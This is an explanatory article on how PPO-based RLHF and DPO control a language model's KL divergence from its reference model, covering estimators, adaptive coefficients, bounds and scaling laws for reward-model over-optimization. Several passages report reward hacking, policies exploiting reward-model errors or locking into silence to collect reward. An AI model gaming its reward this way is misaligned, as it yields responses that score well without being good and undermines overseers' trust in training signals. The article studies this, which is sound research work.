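# How far fine-tuning moves a model: KL control in PPO-based RLHF and in DPO

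## What is a KL budget, and how do PPO and DPO differ?

A language model generates a response to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. Fine-tuning on human preferences shifts these probabilities so that responses people like become more common. Developers usually want to limit the shift, because the starting model already does many things well and the preference data cover only some of them. They usually measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a KL budget is the amount of KL a developer will allow.

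Two fine-tuning methods start from the same initial model and preference data but handle this quantity differently. Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network to score responses, then optimizes the policy against those scores with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference data.

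### Demonstrations, preferences and scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model was the starting point for further training, and a frozen copy of it became the reference policy, written π_ref, from which developers measure drift.

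The contractors then gave their preferences by ranking four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs of one preferred and one rejected response (36 pairs for a ranking of nine). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried asking for an absolute number instead and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

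A preference pair records which response won but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, handles this by assuming that every response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

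Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It takes a prompt and a response, outputs a single number, and is trained to maximize the probability of people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The estimates are rough. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their own training groups about 72% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another at nearly the same rate.

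With PPO, the developer then runs a loop in which the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. This is on-policy training, meaning the policy learns from text it has just produced.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the loop. DPO takes the stored pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, and minimizes a single classification loss over them:

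$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The inner bracket is the margin, which measures how much larger the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses is under the policy than under the reference. The policy and the reference are identical at the start, so the margin begins at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. DPO doesn't generate text from the policy during training, which is a large part of why it takes less compute and is easier to run than PPO.

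### Measuring the distance

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After some fine-tuning, the policy gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio, policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.470 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | +1.609 |

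The reverse KL is the average of the last column, with each response weighted by how often the trained policy produces it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.25(-0.693) + 0.25(-0.470) + 0.5(1.609) \approx 0.51$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Forward KL inverts the ratios and weights each response by how often the reference produces it. For the same two distributions, that gives 0.5(0.693) + 0.4(0.470) + 0.1(−1.609), or about 0.37 nats. The two directions give different values, which is one reason the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, as Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF.

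Forward and reverse KL can differ much more than this. A policy that always answered C would have a reverse KL of log 10, about 2.3 nats, which is the largest value any policy can reach in this example. Its forward KL would be infinite, since the reference often produces A and the policy never would. Reverse KL is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference rarely would, but it increases fairly little when the policy stops producing some of the reference's outputs. From here on, KL means reverse KL unless stated otherwise.

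The always-C case also helps show how large a nat is. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference gave that response probability p, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is −log p nats. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to always giving a response that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 attempts. At 20 nats, the reference would produce the response about once in 485 million attempts.

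Real models have too many possible responses to list in a table like this. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were roughly 10¹¹³ possible responses. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls exact computation of the KL intractable in most cases, and developers estimate it instead. They generate responses with the current policy, subtract each response's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy, and average the differences. Individual differences can be negative, as they are for A and B above, although the true average never is.

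The two directions of KL need different samples, and this matters more than the algebra when comparing PPO with DPO. A developer can estimate forward KL from reference responses collected once, before training. Estimating reverse KL requires new responses from the current policy after each substantial update. PPO already generates these responses as part of training, but DPO doesn't, so a developer using DPO has to generate them separately.

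A KL figure in nats also needs a response length, because the same total can mean quite different amounts of drift per token. The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs at its successive tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues report this sum. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 500-token answer, the same 8 nats would be only 0.016 per token.

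### The objective both methods share

RLHF does not maximize the reward model's score alone. It maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Ziegler and colleagues trained with this penalty in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues kept it for InstructGPT and added an optional term for ordinary pretraining text. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same penalized objective.

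The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. The expected score is 0.6 under the reference and 1.25 under the policy in the table, so fine-tuning has gained 0.65 in reward and moved the policy 0.51 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.05, far less than the gain, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 2 the penalty is 1.03, which exceeds the gain, so the reference is better than this policy. With no penalty, the best policy answers C every time.

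Rafailov and colleagues list that last case, the collapse of a policy onto single high-reward answers, among the things the penalty is there to prevent. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives two further reasons for staying close to the reference. First, the gap between the reward model's score and what people want widens as the policy moves away. Second, the reference has abilities from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning that the reward does not capture, so training could erode them unnoticed. KL is a convenient proxy for such damage, but the same paper notes that, although KL is standard practice, there is no universal reason why it is the right notion of distance.

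### Coefficient, achieved KL and budget

β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence between the policy and the reference. A lot of confusion in this literature starts with reading β as a setting for the distance itself. The achieved KL is the measured distance between the two models, and the KL budget is how much distance a developer decides is acceptable. A developer can hold a budget without writing it into the training code.

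The three-response example shows that the same β can lead to very different distances from the reference. For given scores and a given β, the best policy has a closed form. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, it lies 0.26 nats from the reference. If all the scores are doubled and β stays at 1, it lies 0.92 nats away. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep its scale consistent, but normalization does not make β transferable between projects. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for instance, used a standard PPO coefficient of 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models because those runs benefited from a weaker penalty.

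Ziegler and colleagues found that even with the same reward model and the same β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with "quite different values" of KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL first and varied β during training to reach it.

Theoretical papers often write the budget as a constraint. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) maximizes expected reward subject to KL ≤ ε on every prompt, and calls ε an information budget. The coefficient β then becomes a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the best policy's KL is exactly ε. A binding budget therefore corresponds to some β, but finding that β requires knowing how the rewards are distributed over the reference's responses. The correspondence also holds separately for each prompt, whereas a training run normally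 uses one β for all prompts and reports an average KL. An average of 8 nats can mean 2 nats on most prompts and 40 on a few.

A KL budget can also be enforced as a hard limit, though this is rare. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) tests a policy whose architecture keeps its total KL to the base model below a number supplied as input, set to 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode. The limit held in every case. With 20 nats, the agent used enough of the budget early on to lock into saying nothing, a simple policy that was initially very unlikely under the base model. It also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more rewards in and likewise added KL mostly at the switch itself. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing and managed to stay silent only some of the time. Evidently, a small KL budget can still allow a drastic change in behaviour if keeping up the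 new behaviour adds little KL.

A KL budget also doesn't determine which responses the policy moves toward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which the reference splits nearly all its probability evenly between two responses, and the budget is log 2, about 0.69 nats, just enough to move almost all of that probability onto one of them. RLHF stays within the budget but favors the response with the higher fitted reward, even though the other would have served the population of users far better. This is a worst case built for a proof and shouldn't be taken as typical.

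### What "reward-free" means, and the open question

DPO learns a reward through the policy itself, although people sometimes call it reward-free because it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues define a response's implicit reward as β times the log-ratio of policy to reference. For the policy in the table, with β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.07, −0.05 and +0.16. With these rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people prefer C to A about 56% of the time. If people in the training data prefer C more often than that, training pushes the two log-ratios further apart. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of the same textbook, says that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core". The same network is both the policy and the reward model, so there is no independent score to check the policy against.

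The DPO loss comes from the RLHF objective by a change of variables that expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy. In theory, DPO and PPO therefore aim at the same optimum, with the same β and reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that the KL constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. Lambert goes further, writing that β explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO.

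In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on a film-review task, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, and measured each policy's reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward at every level of KL, even against a version of PPO trained on the true reward. For a small model on a controlled task, this is good evidence that DPO trades reward against KL efficiently. But it doesn't show whether a developer can choose the KL in advance, because in the DPO runs the researchers set β rather than a target KL, and found out the resulting KL afterwards.

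The 2023 DPO paper derived its loss from the KL-penalized objective that RLHF already used. Does this derivation also give DPO control over how far the model drifts?

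## How does a developer set a KL budget in PPO training?

PPO training already produces the samples needed to estimate reverse KL, so a developer can monitor the divergence during a run and change the settings if it grows too fast. These settings affect the divergence less directly than their names suggest. Following β through one training step helps show why.

### One training step

The policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 responses per batch for their style tasks. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used 256 to train LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The reward model gives each finished response a score. The training code also runs the responses through the frozen reference model, which writes nothing itself but supplies the probability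 it would have given to each token. The code then subtracts the penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own samples is the KL, so a policy that maximizes the average of R also maximizes the penalized objective. For a single response, the log-ratio is negative if the policy is less likely to write that response than the reference is, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus.

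The penalty, like the KL itself, is a sum over tokens. Sun and colleagues describe a setup in which every token receives its own penalty and the last token also receives the reward model's score. For example, with β = 0.1, a four-token response with a score of 1.2 and log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.1 receives token rewards of −0.05, +0.02, −0.10 and 1.19, which add up to 1.06. The third token accounts for most of the drift and receives the largest penalty.

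PPO then converts these rewards into advantages. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much better the outcome was after that token than the average outcome from the same point. A separate network, the value network, estimates that average. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before sampling a new one, and a full run used 2 million responses. Training takes a lot of memory because the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference must all be available. Sun and colleagues wrote that a 7-billion-parameter model normally requires eight 80 GB GPUs. They used two by training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

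### Clipping limits each update

PPO has a built-in limit of its own, and it's easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The function that PPO maximizes during an update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}$$

Here A is the advantage and π_old is the policy that sampled the current batch. Once an update has raised the probability of a token with positive advantage by a factor of 1 + ε, the clipped term stops growing. Raising the probability further does not improve the objective, which keeps any single update small.

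Clipping does not limit the policy's total distance from the reference, because π_old moves along with the policy. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference itself, which stays fixed. If ε is 0.2, the probability of a response can grow by roughly 20% per batch. A response with a 10% chance under the reference could then reach nearly 100% within 13 batches, and a run of 2 million responses in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 batches. Sun and colleagues also note that after enough rounds, a policy with clipped updates can still end up reward hacking, which means producing responses that score well without being good.

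### Estimating the KL from samples

The log-ratio in the penalty is the simplest estimator of KL, usually known as k1. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, discussed two alternatives in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), and practitioners call them k2 and k3. Writing w for the reference's probability of a sampled response divided by the policy's, the three are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

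The three-response example from the previous section shows how they differ. The reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The true KL is 0.51 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the sample is A | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| If the sample is B | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| If the sample is C | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
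| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

k1 is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true KL, but it is noisy, and half of the samples here give a negative value. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even an average over many samples can come out negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but here it is biased upwards by 0.22 nats. Its bias shrinks as the two models get closer. For a policy with probabilities of 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19, about 0.06 nats from the reference, k2 is only about 7% too high.

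k3 is unbiased because w − 1 averages zero over the policy's samples. Adding it to k1 leaves the average alone and cancels much of the noise, since w is large precisely when −log w is negative. For a standard error of 0.05 nats in this example, a developer would need about 480 samples with k1 and about 37 with k3.

k3 can become noisier than k1 when the policy is far from the reference model. Suppose the policy has moved to probabilities of roughly 0.0016, 0.068 and 0.930, at a KL of 1.95 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is still about 1.05, but that of k3 is now about 12. Response A appears only about once in 640 samples, with a k3 value of 314. Without it, the average k3 is about 1.46, which is below the true KL. Logged k3 values would therefore tend to understate the drift, with an occasional very large spike.

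Stale samples are another source of error. According to the documentation of TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, its k3 function is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored. On other tokens, the result is still nonnegative but does not estimate either direction of KL. In PPO this matters from the second pass over a batch onwards, because the policy has been updated since it generated the responses.

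Computing part of the average exactly would reduce the noise. At each position in a sampled response, the code can sum over every token in the vocabulary instead of using only the one the policy sampled. This is called Rao–Blackwellization, a technique for replacing a random quantity with its conditional average, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes an estimator of this type. It takes more memory because, as Sun and colleagues note, the code must keep whole distributions over the vocabulary instead of one probability per token.

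The choice of estimator also seems to affect the trained model somewhat. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with different penalties at β = 0.02, three runs each, and had other language models compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The trained model won 46.7% of comparisons with k1, 47.1% with k2 and 49.0% with k3. It won 47.5% with a version of k1 that replaced negative values with zero, which reduces variance but adds bias. It won 48.2% with no penalty, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of accurate KL estimates. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA already restrained the model by leaving most of its weights unchanged, but they lacked the hardware to repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning.

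When the KL term sits directly in the loss instead of in the reward, training follows the gradient of the estimator on samples already drawn. An estimator can be accurate for the KL and still have the wrong gradient. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from his post-training course, gives the open-source library open-instruct as an example of this placement. The gradient of k1 averages zero, so it doesn't pull the policy back. The gradient of k2 averages to that of reverse KL, even though its value is biased. The gradient of k3 averages to that of forward KL, so a developer who puts k3 in the loss logs an estimate of reverse KL but penalizes forward KL. Leaving k1 in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

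### The best policy for a given β

Suppose the training worked perfectly. The resulting policy would have a simple form, which explains much of what β can and can't do. For one prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

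Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the penalized objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". A response that the reference would never produce still has zero probability under π\*, however high its score.

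With scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the formula gives the following policies.

| β | A | B | C | KL in nats | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.26 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

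At β = 1, for instance, the three products are 0.5, 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to 2.326, and dividing each product by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

The reward gained per nat of KL falls as β decreases. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy gains 0.45 in reward for 0.67 more nats, or 0.68 per nat. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25, it gains 0.37 for another 1.02 nats, or 0.36 per nat. At each optimum, the last small increment of KL adds reward at a rate of exactly β per nat. Most precisely, then, β is the reward per nat below which further drift stops being worthwhile, and the rewards determine how far the policy drifts before reaching that rate.

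The formula uses r and β only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. This is why the optimum moved from 0.26 to 0.92 nats when the scores doubled in the previous section. For a budget of half a nat, a developer would need a β of about 0.71 with the original scores and about 1.43 with the doubled ones. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

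How far the policy moves also depends on the reference, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change that. If the scores stay at 0, 1 and 2 and β stays at 1, but the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the optimum is only 0.08 nats from the reference. With the same β, the policy will usually move much less on a prompt where the reference puts nearly all its probability on one response than on a prompt where it spreads probability across several.

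Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly. The example policy in the estimator table has an expected reward of 1.25 at 0.51 nats, while the best possible reward at that distance is about 1.31. Ziegler and colleagues measured the same kind of gap on a task where a classifier supplied a known reward. They drew many continuations from the starting model and weighted them by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy without any training. After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main experiments, PPO earned significantly less reward than this optimum at the same KL, though longer training largely closed the gap. The comparison was impractical at larger KLs because reweighting depends on the starting model producing good continuations by chance, and these become very rare as the optimal policy moves away from it. Reweighting would be a poor substitute for PPO for the same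 reason.

### Steering β towards a target

Since no one knows in advance which β will give 8 nats, Ziegler and colleagues let the training code look for it. The code measures the current policy's KL, D, and compares it with the target, T. It limits the relative error e to ±0.2 and then adjusts β:

$$e = \min\big(0.2,\; \max(-0.2,\; D/T - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

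The factor 0.1, which they chose, sets how strongly β responds to the error. Suppose the target is 8 nats, β is 0.1 and the measured KL is 10. The relative error is 2/8 = 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the measured KL were 8.8 instead, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1% to 0.101. When the measured KL is below the target, the error is negative and β falls, so β stays constant only when the two are equal.

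At 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double, so with one update per batch, a poor starting value can affect dozens of batches before the controller corrects it. The small steps also prevent a noisy KL estimate from one batch from changing the penalty by much. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones. For their two summarization tasks, they went back to fixed coefficients, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

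The style tasks show why someone might fix the value of the KL itself. The people who compared continuations judged only their style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Because the penalty helped define the task, runs that ended at different KLs would in effect have trained the model on different tasks.

The method resembles a standard way of solving constrained problems. Maximizing reward subject to KL ≤ ε leads to the Lagrangian

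$$L(\pi,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

For a fixed β, the term βε is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under the ordinary penalty. To find the right β, the standard algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting β, which it raises when the KL exceeds ε and lowers when the KL is below ε. The controller also adjusts β this way, but in percentage steps, which keep β above zero. With either method, β can fall almost to zero if the policy stays within its budget, so leaving some of the budget unused does no harm.

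A penalty and a constraint behave quite differently when the reward model makes a large mistake. Suppose it wrongly scores response C at 10 instead of 2. With β fixed at 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability above 99.9%, and its KL from the reference rises from 0.26 to about 2.3 nats. A constraint of 0.26 nats would hold C to about 37%, whatever its score. The fixed penalty lets the policy move furthest when the score is most exaggerated, which is a serious weakness if the developer is worried about exaggerated scores. A controller would raise β until the KL came back down, but the policy could exceed the target for many batches first.

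A similar lag may explain a result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). With an adaptive controller and an initial coefficient of 0.05, the reward of a PPO run began to fall partway through training. By then the policy had moved far from where it started, and the KL term had grown large enough to dominate the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. The comparison rests on a small ablation, and its authors had a stake in the outcome because the paper presents a competing algorithm, whose coefficient gave steadier control.

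Lambert traces the idea back to the original PPO paper, which included a variant that doubled or halved the KL coefficient to keep the KL near a target. In that variant, the KL measured distance from the previous policy, so it served the same purpose as clipping. Later work on constrained reinforcement learning used PID controllers, which respond to the accumulated error and its rate of change as well as its current size. According to Lambert, developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term.

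### What a developer can change during a run

β and the target are the obvious settings, but a developer can also limit the final KL without touching either.

| Setting | What changing it does |
|---|---|
| β | Raises or lowers the reward that an additional nat must bring |
| Target KL | Moves the level at which the controller leaves β alone |
| Stopping point | Ends the drift at its current level |
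| Checkpoint | Selects a saved copy of the policy from earlier in the run |
| Reference | Moves the point from which the code measures KL |

The stopping point matters because a run usually ends before the policy has converged. Sun and colleagues saw win rates rise until about 100 steps and then level off. They built on AlpacaFarm, a training and evaluation platform whose developers had found the best results between 20 and 80 PPO steps in their own setup and chose among checkpoints by simulated win rate. A developer can enforce a KL budget by making the same selection only among checkpoints with an acceptable KL.

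*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) applies a budget to whole runs. It trains a model to write in several styles at once, using adaptive KL control and searching over initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. It discards every run that finishes above a KL of 20, because larger values had gone together with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This threshold came from looking at outputs, which is probably the most sensible way to choose one, but it applies only to that task and response length.

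Changing the reference is the least transparent option. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1 in the three-response example, makes the result the new reference and trains again with the same β and scores. The second stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again, so the final policy is the one in the row for β = 0.5. The KLs for the two stages are 0.26 and 0.21 nats, which add up to 0.47, but the final policy is 0.92 nats from the original reference. Because the KLs of successive stages don't add up to the total, a developer with a budget for the whole process has to keep the first model and measure against it.

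The sampling temperature is part of the reference. Before training on the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues divided the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, by a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. Their KL figures therefore measure distance from this sharpened model, not from the original model.

Measuring the KL is useful even when it doesn't feed into the reward. Lambert shows the log of a run with β = 0 on OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL to the reference rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he considers healthy. He treats a very large KL as a probable sign of a bug or a broken model. If the KL keeps rising after the reward has stopped climbing, the policy is still drifting from the reference without earning more reward.

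### A bound on the drift

A controller reacts to drift after it has happened. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a guarantee in advance. If every score from the reward model lies between −R′ and R′, then the policy that RLHF produces satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The proof uses the closed-form optimal policy, whose log-ratio to the reference is r/β − log Z. Its KL is therefore its expected reward divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, log Z is at least the reference's expected reward divided by β. The KL is therefore at most the gain in expected reward divided by β. That gain can't exceed 2R′, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, so the KL is at most 2R′/β.

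We can shift the example's scores of 0, 1 and 2 to −1, 0 and 1 without changing the optimum, which gives R′ = 1. The bound and the proof's intermediate step then compare with the true values as follows.

| β | KL of the optimum | Reward gain divided by β | 2R′/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.91 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 5.31 | 8 |

The bound is 4 to 8 times too large here, and for the two smaller values of β it exceeds 2.30 nats, the most that any policy could reach in this example. It is even looser in real training. With scores clipped to between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it allows 200 nats, ten times the level at which runs were discarded in the multi-style experiments. The bound is too loose for choosing β, but it shows that the drift is finite and shrinks as β grows, provided the scores are bounded. Song and colleagues defend that condition by noting that developers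 routinely clip or normalize rewards during PPO training.

The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. PPO doesn't, and seeds with the same β can end at different KLs, so the proof as stated doesn't cover an actual run. But the same limit holds for any policy that does better than the reference on the penalized objective. The reference has a KL of zero, so such a policy's expected reward minus β times its KL exceeds the reference's expected reward. Rearranging shows that its KL is less than its reward gain divided by β. A developer can check this condition from the quantities that PPO already records. If a run's average penalized reward has dropped below its starting value, the guarantee no longer holds, and that would be a good reason to stop and read the policy's outputs.

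Even a tight limit on the KL only loosely constrains individual responses, because KL is an average. Song and colleagues calculate that, with a KL of ε, the policy's probability for a response y can be up to exp(ε/π(y|x)) times the reference's. With a budget of 2 nats, a policy could give one answer 10% of the time even if the reference would give it only about once in 5 billion attempts. A reward model trained on ordinary responses would have had little chance to learn how good such an answer is.

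## Does a KL budget prevent over-optimization?

A policy trained for long enough against an imperfect reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and then its score keeps rising while its responses get worse. This is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A KL budget prevents over-optimization only if the reward model stays accurate enough for every policy within the budget.

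### A reward model in place of people

Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", scores. To make training data, they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores along the way. The scale starts at zero for the initial policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

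They optimized with PPO, using no KL penalty in the main runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but selecting the highest-scoring response changes how often each response appears, so the resulting distribution also has a KL divergence from the initial model's.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL grew. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using the square root of the KL as the distance d:

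$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how much real improvement the proxy offers at first, and b describes how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. The RL curve has an infinite slope at zero KL, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small KLs.

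Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points, d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. On these curves, when each method reaches four times its own best KL, best-of-n has lost its entire gold-score gain, while PPO still has about 61% of its peak gain. PPO loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times its best KL.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

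One of their sample questions was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though. The top choice among 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently misjudges some answers too.

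Larger proxies had smaller values of b and reached higher peaks. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This evidence covers only two policy sizes, but it suggests that the right budget depends much more on the reward model than on the policy.

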